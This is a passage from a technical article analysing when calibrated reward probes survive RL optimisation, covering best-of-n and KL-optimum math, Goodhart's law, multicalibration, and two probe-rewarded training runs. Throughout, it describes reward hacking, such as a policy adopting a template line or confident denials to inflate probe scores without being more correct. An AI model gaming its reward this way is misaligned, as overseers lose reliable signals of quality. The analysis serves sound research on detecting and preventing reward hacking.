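$$P_1(Y=1 \mid x, S=s) = \frac{\sum_{y:\,S=s} g_x(s)\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(Y=1 \mid x,y)}{\sum_{y:\,S=s} g_x(s)\,\pi_0(y \mid x)} = P_0(Y=1 \mid x, S=s) = s.$$

The factor $g_x(s)$ is the same in every term, so it cancels. The new policy changes how often different scores occur, but not the mix of outputs at each score.

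Best-of-$n$ selection has this form. It draws $n$ outputs from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $F_x(s)$ be the chance that a random output for prompt $x$ scores at most $s$. If there are no ties, an output with score $s$ wins when the other $n-1$ all score lower, so its probability is multiplied by $n F_x(s)^{n-1}$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same formula. If ties are possible and are broken at random, the factor is different but still depends only on the score.

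The exact optimum of KL-penalised training has this form too. Define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{S(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

For any policy $\pi$, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, the penalised objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0\,e^{S/\beta}}{\pi}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

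Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It multiplies each output's probability by $e^{S/\beta}/Z(x)$.

Here is an invented prompt for which the original model's answers have three possible scores, all calibrated:

| Score | Original share | Best of 4 | KL optimum, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
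| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mean score | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

In each column, the fraction of good answers equals the mean score, so the calibration gap stays at zero. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) studies how to steer generative models using substitutes for a reward that is harder to evaluate. In the notation used here, its results imply that weak optimisation of a calibrated score raises the true reward by about $\mathrm{Var}(S)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is the variance over the original answers to the prompt. For the prompt in the table, this approximation gives 0.18, and the exact gain is 0.195. An imperfect probe can therefore be useful, but only if its score varies between answers to the same prompt, which is why Wolf and colleagues checked the variance of their rewards before training.

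Under these conditions, stronger optimisation can never make the policy worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as best-of-$n$ selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If the score is calibrated, the expected true reward can only rise, because the true frequency of good outputs rises with the score.

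A rise followed by a fall is therefore evidence that the score was not calibrated for that prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes a small example exactly. Under the KL optimum, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as the penalty weakens. Under best-of-$n$, it rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as $n$ grows. Neither method can have damaged the proxy, since both reweight outputs by the proxy's value alone. The true reward falls because, even before optimisation, the output with the highest proxy value had a true reward of only 0.10.

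### Why calibration across prompts is not enough

The cancellation works only within a single prompt, because $Z(x)$ and $F_x$ depend on the other answers available for that prompt. For example, two answers with a score of 0.6 get different factors if one is the best available answer to its prompt and the other is the worst.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, are equally common, and half of the original model's answers to each score 0.6. Of the answers scored 0.6, 40% of A's and 80% of B's are good, so the score is right on average. The remaining answers score 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, and those scores are accurate. Best-of-4 selection returns an answer scored 0.6 for A 94% of the time, but for B only 6% of the time. Nearly all the selected answers scored 0.6 therefore come from A, and only 42.5% of them are good. The calibration gap over both prompts grows from zero to 0.09, even though selection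 has not changed any answer.

The direction of the error depends on the example. If the 0.6 answers to prompt A had been the better ones, the scores would have become too low instead. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. A reliability plot that pools prompts, as those of Prasad and colleagues do, can't show which way the errors will go.

A score that is calibrated within every prompt also stays calibrated however the mix of prompts changes. This helps in their setup, where the prompt for a correction contains the policy's earlier answer and the claim to be corrected. As the policy learns, it makes different mistakes, so the correction prompts change.

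### How real training differs from selection

Selection picks from answers that the original model would have written anyway. Training changes the model's weights, and a change that makes one answer more likely also alters the probability of many others, including answers with the same score. The following example shows how this can destroy calibration even when the score is calibrated within the prompt and the probe uses a frozen reading.

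A model writes 100 answers to a prompt. Half of them end with a particular closing line, the template, and the probe's score depends only on whether the line is there:

| | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With template | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Without template | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |

The scores start out calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80. Strong best-of-$n$ selection would return only answers with the closing line, of which 80% are correct. But the policy can reach the same mean score of 0.8 by adding the closing line to every answer. Accuracy is then still 0.5, so the calibration gap is 0.3, and the AUROC falls to 0.5 because all scores are equal. If only half of the answers without the line gain it, the mean score is 0.65, the gap is 0.15, and the AUROC is 0.65. Only 60% of the answers scored 0.8 are then correct.

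*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, gives a formula that shows where this departs from the ideal. Under the exact KL optimum, the odds between two outputs are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S(x,y_1) - S(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

so outputs with equal scores keep their original odds. In the example, the odds of correct to wrong among answers with the template started at 4 to 1 and ended at 1 to 1. No reweighting by score can do that.

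Training can still end up there because a real network cannot represent or reach every possible policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximising the penalised objective over any restricted set of policies selects the policy in that set closest to $\pi^*$ in KL divergence, which need not be a pure reweighting by score.

The KL penalty favours selection over the template, but only slightly. If the new answers with the template resemble the old ones, the penalty is $0.92\beta$ for the policy that writes the line everywhere and $0.69\beta$ for pure selection. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value Prasad and colleagues used, the difference is less than 0.005 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A difference that small would hardly matter if the template is much easier to learn than the correct answer.

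It matters where in the answer the template comes. If it is an opening line, a policy that writes it more often and otherwise continues as before will be right 80% of the time, just as with selection. A closing line comes after the model has already committed to an answer, so the model can learn to add it whether or not the answer is right. Training does favour correct answers at first, because their mean score is 0.68 against 0.32 for wrong ones. But this difference shrinks as the template spreads, and once every answer has the line, all advantages are zero and learning stops. Which habit wins depends on the speed of learning, and calibration on the original answers gives no information about that. (Training runs on arithmetic, where a program can check each answer, show a template effect of this kind.)

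Training can also expose errors that were too rare to notice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a model that writes bad outputs with a small probability $\epsilon$ and a judge that overrates them. Before optimisation, the judge's average error over the model's outputs is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the judge looks well calibrated. Strong optimisation then concentrates the model on the bad outputs.

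Suppose a probe scores answers to a prompt, and of every 1,000 answers, 999 score 0.80 and are right 80% of the time, while one scores 0.95 and is always wrong. The calibration gap is below 0.001, and a test on 500 labelled answers would include none of the rare kind about 61% of the time. But at $\beta = 0.02$, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of the rare kind by $e^{0.15/0.02}$, or about 1,800. The rare kind then makes up 64% of answers, and the mean score rises to 0.90 while only 28% of answers are right. Best-of-1,000 selection has nearly the same effect.

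The preservation result still holds in this example, since a score of 0.95 meant a zero chance of being right both before and after training. Under this result, the true frequency at each score stays the same, even where the score was wrong to begin with. This is a problem in practice because high scores, which matter most after training, often have the fewest labels.

A strong KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) bounds the factor by which the KL optimum can change an output's probability. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound implies a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, no output can become more than 7.4 times as common. With $\beta = 0.02$, the bound is $e^{50}$, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice. Replacing the reference model during the run loosens the bound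 further, because the exponents add. Two stages that each reach their optimum multiply the original probability of an output with score $S$ by a factor proportional to $e^{2S/\beta}$.

The alternative is to label the outputs that training might favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on how much a policy loses when it optimises a recalibrated reward $r$ instead of the true reward $h$. In the notation used here, the loss is at most

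$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. The factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy to its probability under $\rho$, where the policy can be the trained one or any that lies between it and the ideal one. If the labelled outputs come from the original model, $C$ can be enormous, and even a tiny variance then guarantees little.

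Their remedy, envelope sampling, starts from a model already optimised against the uncorrected judge. It keeps that model's rarer outputs with higher probability, and experts label the ones it keeps. In tests on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, recalibrating the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while recalibrating it with labels on the original model's outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which the researchers concede one usually can't verify.

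### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

These failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Calibration protects much better against some of these than others.

Regressional Goodhart arises when a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for favourable noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. When the proxy is 2, the expected value of the goal is 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards this as the easiest form to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it, in this example by halving the proxy. A calibrated score already includes this correction. Manheim and Garrabrant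 call the regressional effect unavoidable, and selecting by an imperfect score does achieve less than selecting by the true value, but a calibrated score still predicts the expected result.

A closely related effect is known in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Khalaf and colleagues call the same effect the "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. For example, suppose ten answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and a probe estimates each chance with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.65, or about 0.75 with a hundred answers, but the chosen answer will still have a 50% chance of being right.

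An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas a calibrated estimate matches the average truth among cases that receive that estimate. A calibrated probe that couldn't tell the ten answers apart would score them all at 0.5, and whichever one was chosen would, on average, be as good as its score. The curse can return if researchers fit the correction to few labels, because the correction is then noisy too, especially at the top of the scale.

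*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise causes only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the noise has heavy tails, and large errors are common enough relative to large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. A calibration curve would then have to slope downwards at the top. The usual corrections, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression, fit curves that never slope downwards, so they would leave the highest scores too high.

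In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A policy can cause extremal Goodhart by writing kinds of text absent from the probe's training data or, in effect, by concentrating on the rare overrated answers described above. A calibration test on typical outputs offers little protection in either case.

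The template is an example of causal Goodhart. The closing line and the correct answer originally went together because they shared a cause, such as the model's familiarity with the question. If the model adds the line regardless of that cause, the two no longer go together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how true reward first rises and then falls under learned reward models, gives a similar example. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

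In the adversarial form, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* assumed that its models were not capable enough to do this and warned that its results might not extend to models that were. That assumption was about the models of 2022, and there is no reason to apply it to current ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also count the "cobra effect" as adversarial. In this effect, an incentive changes what an agent pursues, and the agent then raises the measure in a way its designer did not consider. Rewarding a policy with a probe's score is an incentive of this sort. A policy that learns the template because of the reward could therefore be an example of either the causal or the adversarial form, even if it has no intention to deceive.

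### Multicalibration

If ordinary calibration is too weak to survive training, one can ask for more of it. Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration with respect to a whole class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\,(Y - S) \mid S = s\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } s.$$

Here $X$ is the information the score depends on. If each $c$ is 1 inside some group and 0 outside it, this is subgroup calibration. Richer classes can include functions that vary smoothly, for example with answer length.

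This helps with distribution shift because one can write an average over the new population as a weighted average over the old one. Let $w(X)$ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of $X$, and assume that the chance of a good outcome given $X$ has not changed, a condition called covariate shift. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y - S \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,(Y - S) \mid S = s]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X) \mid S = s]},$$

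which is zero if $w$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. The score therefore remains calibrated under every shift whose ratio is in the class.

Kim and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 as "universal adaptability". *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes it as using one dataset to build a predictor that estimates the average outcome with little bias on any new population within a broad class of shifts. According to *HappyMap* (2023), multi-accuracy, a weaker condition that drops the conditioning on $S = s$, is enough for estimating averages. It would also be enough to keep the calibration gap near zero. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory to show when multicalibration itself carries over to the new population.

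Multicalibration is useful for reward probes because all the labels can come from the original model. Researchers don't need to know in advance which shift training will cause, only that it belongs to the class. If a probe is multicalibrated over types of claim, it stays calibrated when the policy shifts from vague corrections to ones with exact dates. Best-of-$n$ and the KL optimum are special cases in which the ratio depends only on the prompt and the score.

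But multicalibration over the obvious groups does not prevent the template failure. The probe is already calibrated both for answers with the template and for answers without it. The share of correct answers among those with the template then drops from 80% to 50%. If $X$ records only the presence of the template, this drop breaks the assumption of covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such cases, but the class must then contain ratios that depend on the outcome as well as on $X$. In the example, correct answers with the template become 1.25 times as common and wrong ones 5 times as common, so the class would need a function that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

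If $X$ is instead the full text, correctness depends only on $X$, so covariate shift holds. But the ratio still takes the values 1.25 and 5, so some function in the class must separate right from wrong answers that have the same closing line. A probe calibrated with respect to that function would have to detect correctness itself. Multicalibration can therefore make a probe robust to shifts that researchers can describe using recognisable features, but it can't replace knowledge of what the probe is supposed to measure.

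### Which uses of a score need calibration

A reward often works even if it isn't a probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that reward models trained on pairwise human preferences can learn only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the fit unchanged. Training on such rewards is still standard practice. Subtracting the group mean removes any offset shared by all responses to a prompt, and in the KL optimum the offset cancels against $Z(x)$. Halving every score has the same effect on that optimum as doubling $\beta$.

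Best-of-$n$ selection for one prompt requires even less. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation leaves the choice unchanged. Correct order is often enough for policy gradients too, but not always, because they raise the average score over everything that might follow from a choice. Suppose a model can begin an answer in one of two ways. The first opening always leads to an answer with a 50% chance of being right. The second leads, at random, to an answer with either a 90% or a 20% chance, each half of the time, which averages 55%. With calibrated scores, the second opening has the higher average score. A class weight of 2 distorts the scores, turning 0.5 into 0.67, 0.9 into 0.95 and 0.2 into 0.33. Their order is unchanged, but the first opening now averages 0.67 and the second only 0.64, so training favours the worse opening.

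Correlation alone also gives some guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound grows with the proxy reward and its correlation with the true reward, and shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. In the template example, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.6 at the start. By the time every answer has the template, the policy has moved too far for the bound to guarantee any improvement, and correctness has not improved.

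Calibration matters more when one group contains different kinds of action. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the scores of retractions by 0.65, so a retraction scored at 0.95 receives a reward of about 0.62. By their design, a correction should receive more than that only if it has at least a 62% chance of being right. If all correction scores were 0.15 too high, a correction with a 50% chance would receive 0.65, more than the retraction. Subtracting the group mean would not remove this error, since it affects only some members of the group, and the policy would learn to guess where it should admit uncertainty.

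Caps and thresholds have a similar weakness. Prasad and colleagues capped the reward at 0.65 for corrections that failed a stricter check for specificity. If the class weight shifted the correction probe's scores as the formula predicts, the cap took effect at a true probability of 48%, and all corrections that failed the check but were above that probability got the same reward. Miscalibration matters less for a threshold that researchers choose on labelled data, because their choice can compensate for scores that are too high or too low. But the threshold stays correct only as long as the scores don't shift.

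Deciding when to call a more expensive verifier also requires true probabilities. Prasad and colleagues suggest calling one when the probe's confidence is low. If a mistake is five times as bad as a call to the verifier, the call is worthwhile whenever the output's probability of being right is between 0.2 and 0.8. But if a class weight of 2 has distorted the scores, raw scores in that range correspond to true probabilities between 0.11 and 0.67. The system would then accept outputs with a 70% chance of being right, when it should have had them checked.

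Finally, anyone who reads the mean score as the fraction of good outputs needs a calibration gap close to zero, though not full calibration.

### Direct and indirect pressure on activations

The preservation result assumes that the score is a fixed function of the text. With a current reading, the same text can score differently as training proceeds, and the size of the change depends on how the training method uses the probe.

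One possibility is to include the probe's output in a loss and differentiate through it. For a logistic probe with weight vector $w$ and activation vector $z_\theta(y)$, the gradient of the score is

$$\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y) = s_\theta(y)\,\big(1 - s_\theta(y)\big)\left(\frac{\partial z_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} w.$$

An update in this direction moves the activations along $w$ for the same text, whether or not the text is true. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.8 requires increasing the logit by 2.8, and the network can do this without changing its answers. This directly increases the part of the calibration gap that comes from shifted activations.

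A standard policy gradient does not contain $\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)$, so it puts only indirect pressure on the activations. Training updates the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely, and these updates also change the activations.

These side effects may change the probe's scores systematically. The model computes its next token from the same activations that the probe takes as input, so a change that favours the style of high-scoring answers may also push the activations of other texts in the direction of $w$. Theory doesn't determine the size or sign of this effect, but the cancellation no longer applies. The final policy results from rewards computed with many successive versions of the model, so it is not a reweighting of the original outputs by the final version's scores.

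Training can also put direct pressure on the probe's score without taking gradients through the probe. An evolutionary method, for example, perturbs the weights at random and keeps the variants with the highest current readings. It never differentiates the probe, but it favours any perturbation that raises the score, including one that changes only the activations. Researchers apply a mild form of the same selection when they do several training runs with a current reading and keep the checkpoint with the highest mean score, even if every update was an ordinary policy gradient.

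## Training runs checked by a language-model judge

In two published cases, researchers rewarded a policy with probe scores and had a stronger language model grade the outcome. Both policies improved according to the judge. Neither team published a reliability curve for its trained policy, but their tables contain enough numbers to partly check the calibration. In the second case, which used probes for written grading criteria, the probe scores appear to have ended up well above the true values.

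### One step of the hallucination run

Prasad and colleagues used three copies of Gemma-3-12B-IT: the policy, the KL reference and the frozen copy for the probes. A training step went as follows:

1. The policy writes long answers to factual prompts, 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per batch.
2. A localisation probe, itself a small four-layer transformer, reads the frozen copy's activations and marks which tokens belong to a checkable claim.
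3. A classification probe scores each marked claim and flags it as probably false if the score is at least 0.7.
4. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 short continuations. The prompt tells it that a grader has flagged a claim in a student's text, and that it can correct the claim, retract it or maintain it.
5. A correction probe scores the corrections and a retraction probe scores the retractions. The score is the probability that the probe gives to "fixed" or "correctly retracted".
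6. After subtracting the mean reward of each group of 32, the optimiser updates the policy on 32,768 continuations at once.

According to the paper's appendix, the base model writes the texts in step 4. This presumably means the current policy, since the training data are, also according to the appendix, never more than four updates old. The distinction matters because the texts would not shift at all if the probe scored only those written by the base model.

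### Safeguards in the reward

Several rules stand between the probe's score and the reward:

| Safeguard | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Probes run on the original Gemma | Higher scores from shifted activations |
| KL penalty | Weight 0.02, reference replaced every 192 steps | Drift into unnatural text |
| Clipping | Scores limited to 0.1–0.95 | Rewarding noise at the ends of the scale |
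| Legibility check | Reward of −0.2 for garbled, badly formatted or overlong text | Gibberish that happens to score well |
| Substance checks | Reward of 0 for vague text or text that mentions the grading; cap of 0.65 for corrections that fail a stricter test | Safe generalities that correct nothing |
| Action check | Reward of 0 if the text does not do what its label says | Retractions that pass as corrections |
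| Cap on retractions | Scores multiplied by 0.65 | A policy that retracts everything |
| Ratio control | Target of 60% corrections, 40% retractions | Either action crowding out the other |

The ratio control works by subtracting a number $\lambda$ from every retraction's score before clipping. It starts at zero, and after each step

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4),$$

where $\hat r$ is the share of retractions among the valid continuations. If 60% of them are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04, and retracting pays a little less at the next step.

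The legibility, substance and action checks prompt the original Gemma to judge the text's form and specificity. Whether a correction is true affects the reward only through the two reward probes, so these checks limit how a policy can exploit a miscalibrated probe but don't improve the probe's calibration.

Two reward rules together discourage the policy from maintaining flagged claims, even when it should. Any readable, specific correction earns at least 0.1, however low its score, and the published procedure gives no positive reward for maintaining a claim. But about one flagged claim in ten is not false and should be maintained. The untrained model maintained these claims about 37% of the time, while the trained policy almost never did.

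The reward probes could not have prevented this, because their training data contained only responses to false claims. A "correction" of a true claim is always bad, so the frequency of good corrections among true claims is zero, but the reward is always positive. A reliability plot drawn only on false claims can't show this failure of subgroup calibration.

### What the run achieved

Gemini, which had supplied the training labels, also graded the results on 999 held-out prompts. The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims. The counts and rates below are averages over three runs, calculated from its appendix. The untrained model makes about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained policy makes about 9.6 when it inserts corrections and retractions into the text as it writes. These interventions resolve 3.1 of the false claims but also spoil 0.9 claims that were not false,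 which leaves 7.4, or 42% of the original number.

Prasad and colleagues split the 58% reduction in false claims into three parts. About 10 percentage points come from the policy itself, which makes fewer false claims even without interventions in the text. About 35 points come from the effect of inserted interventions on what the model writes next. The remaining 13 points are the net effect of the interventions on the claims they address. Retractions account for more of this than corrections do, so part of the reduction comes from false claims that the model withdrew without replacing them with true ones.

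Not all of this is due to the reward. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted interventions already achieves a reduction of about 31%, although only about a fifth of its interventions on false claims succeed. Seeing itself corrected evidently makes the model more careful even when the corrections are poor. The 58% is therefore a weak measure of how well the reward worked. A better one is the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model goes on to fix or properly retract, here with one attempt per claim and nothing inserted into the text:

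| Step | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 53% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 31% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 44% | 16.4 |
| 240 | 14% | 39% | 53% | 16.1 |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | 56% | 15.6 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 52% | 15.8 |

By step 60 the policy had learned the easy strategy of retracting nearly everything. By step 96 the share of correct retractions had fallen by more than half and fixes had become more common, as the ratio control was designed to ensure. Over the whole run, the success rate tripled and the rate of fixes quadrupled. Total success fell slightly after step 300 in all three runs, but fixes were still rising, so a change in the mix of actions could explain the fall.

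The reward applied only to interventions, so the drop in false claims in the answers themselves is a side effect. Answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims after training, against 63.6 before, so claiming less does not explain the drop. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2.

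Two abandoned experiments give some idea of what the probes contributed, though neither was a controlled comparison with the final method. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded the policy with Gemma's own ratings of its interventions, and the policy hallucinated more. This shows that a reward with poor discrimination can increase hallucination. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data used for the correction probe, which raised the rate of fixes by only 2 to 4%.

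The probes cost less than Gemini, but the usual comparison overstates the saving. The estimate of about $344,000 for Gemini counts only web-search fees, at $35 per thousand requests. The $3,800 for the probes covers 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs but leaves out the labels, which took about a million requests to check claims in batches of ten and some 660,000 to grade interventions. At the same fee and one search per request, the labels would cost nearly $60,000. Including them would reduce the saving for a single run from a factor of ninety to five or six, though later runs can reuse the labels.

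### What happened to the probes

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the classification probe on the policy's own activations. With interventions inserted in the text, 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of all false claims (its recall). Without insertion, the figures were 88% and 61%. These numbers mean little without the corresponding ones for the untrained model, which follow from the same appendix:

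| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged, no insertion | 62% | 61% |
| Other claims flagged, no insertion | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| False claims flagged, with insertion | 62% | 56% |
| Other claims flagged, with insertion | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Without insertion, the probe behaves almost exactly as before at its threshold of 0.7. Its calibration may still have slipped slightly, because the policy improved, with false claims falling from 27.6% to 24.9% of all claims. If 70% of claims scored 0.70 were false at the start, and the score distributions of false claims and of other claims have not changed, Bayes' rule implies that 67% of claims with that score are now false.

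With insertion, both rates fell. This would happen if all the scores had dropped slightly but kept their order. It could also happen if the claims themselves had changed, with the remaining false ones harder to recognise and the true ones more obviously true. Running the probe on the frozen copy's activations for the same answers would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report no such comparison for this probe.

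The paper compares running the reward probes on the policy's activations with running them on the frozen copy's. The policy wrote 32 interventions per flagged claim, a majority vote chose between correcting and retracting, and the probe picked the best candidate. With the policy's activations, 22.9% of correctly flagged false claims were fixed and 32.4% were properly retracted. With the frozen copy's activations, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. The paper's text describes this as a single run, but its appendix lists three, and in each the two readings agree to within one percentage point.

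This is good evidence that the shift in activations did not upset the ranking, with two qualifications. Best-of-32 tests only the order of the scores, so it would not have detected a uniform rise of 0.2. The test also had little room to show a difference, because best-of-32 raised the trained policy's total success rate only from 52% to 55%, compared with 17% to 31% for the untrained model. Even a badly damaged ranking could not have lowered the trained policy's total success rate much.

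The gain after training may be small because the policy now writes 32 similar interventions, which leaves the probe little to choose between. Or the probe may have become worse at telling good from bad among the texts that training favours. The first explanation would be harmless, but the second would mean that the probe ranked candidates within a prompt less accurately than before, with either model's activations. Computing the AUROC for each claim's 32 candidates before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

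The paper does not give the mean score of the policy's corrections, which is needed to measure the correction probe's calibration. If the policy kept to the target of 60% corrections, about 28% of its corrections of false claims were good at step 360, or about 24% of all its corrections when claims flagged in error are included. A calibrated probe should therefore have given the policy's corrections a mean score of about 0.24. The training code must have computed these scores at every step, and Gemini graded the policy at eight points in the run, so the calibration gap could have been plotted with almost no extra work. The paper does show one failed correction with a score of 0.785, but a single example cannot show how common such errors are.

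The appendix gives reasons to want that plot. It contains randomly drawn examples of the trained policy's interventions. In the first 17, all 11 corrections open with the words "actually, let me check that", and nine then deny that something exists or happened, such as a mechanism, law, study or book. Two corrections that the paper shows from the untrained model open differently and are more varied. Denial works well against invented citations, which are common among hallucinations, but it fails when the thing is real. One correction denies that a real maker of surgical instruments was notable, and another claims that a comedian who has published several books never published one.

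So the policy seems to have converged on a template, and the probe's scores for it could be accurate or far too high. We can't tell which from the KL divergence between the original model and the policy. It averaged only 0.013 to 0.019 per token, but the researchers measured it on claims in ordinary answers, and the template appears in the interventions.

Success, as graded by Gemini, tripled while the probe's scores rose. If the policy had been fooling the probe with text that a web search could refute, success would have stayed flat or fallen. But the grades can't reveal an error that Gemini and the probe share. The evaluation used the same judge, prompts and search tools as the labelling, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels consistent by construction. If Gemini tends to accept a confident denial followed by a general statement, the probe will have learned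 to reward that pattern, the policy will have learned to write it, and Gemini will have accepted the result.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that behaviour was far easier to change than representations. With a frozen reading, the policy earns no reward for changing its representations, so the run didn't test whether it would change them if rewarded for doing so. The run does show that 360 ordinary updates at a low learning rate did not disturb the probes' ranking as a side effect. The researchers call this a first data point, and their caveat about further optimisation still applies.

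### Rubric probes and their rising rewards

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses a probe to compute the reward for answers to science questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, such as "states the result in seconds". A linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. The policy is a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, so training it doesn't change the model that supplies the probe's activations. GPT-4o provided the 3,766 labels and also graded the final policy on 100 held-out questions.

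With the probe as the reward, the policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 in 800 steps. The score reached 0.594 when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged by writing out a verdict on every criterion. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 hours with the written verdicts. The probe's lead in quality is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the written verdicts) and each score comes from a single training run.

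The improvement over the untrained policy is much better supported, partly because the researchers also tested it without their labelling judge. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, a member of the team preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the original's 6 times, and marked the rest as ties or unsure. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The hallucination run has no comparable check.

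The paper contains no ECE, Brier score or reliability curve. It uses "calibrated" to mean that the probe was fitted and its threshold chosen on labelled data. Even before training, the probe was less accurate when the text changed. Its macro-F1, which averages its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was 0.835 on answers to held-out questions and fell to 0.741 when the researchers added answers written by two other language models.

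A rough calibration gap can be worked out for the end of training. If criterion scores match true frequencies whatever a criterion's weight, the mean reward should equal the mean rubric score. The researchers report rewards for eight groups of four responses at step 800:

| Judge used as reward | Mean reward at step 800 | GPT-4o score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.643 | +0.27 |
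| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.506 | +0.49 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.594 | +0.11 |

The comparison is loose because the rewards come from only 32 responses per judge and the GPT-4o scores come from other questions. If the rewards come from training questions, the policy had trained on each of them about four times and may really answer them better. The scales may also differ, since one of the GPT-4o scores is negative, which a weighted average of satisfied criteria can't be. But all three rows share these problems, and the gap for the written verdicts is only 0.11, so the probes' larger gaps probably reflect scores that were too high.

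It is unclear how much of the 0.27 gap came from training. The paper doesn't report the untrained policy's mean reward. The researchers also weighted the positive class when fitting the probe, which can shift every score, so part of the gap may have existed before the policy's first update.

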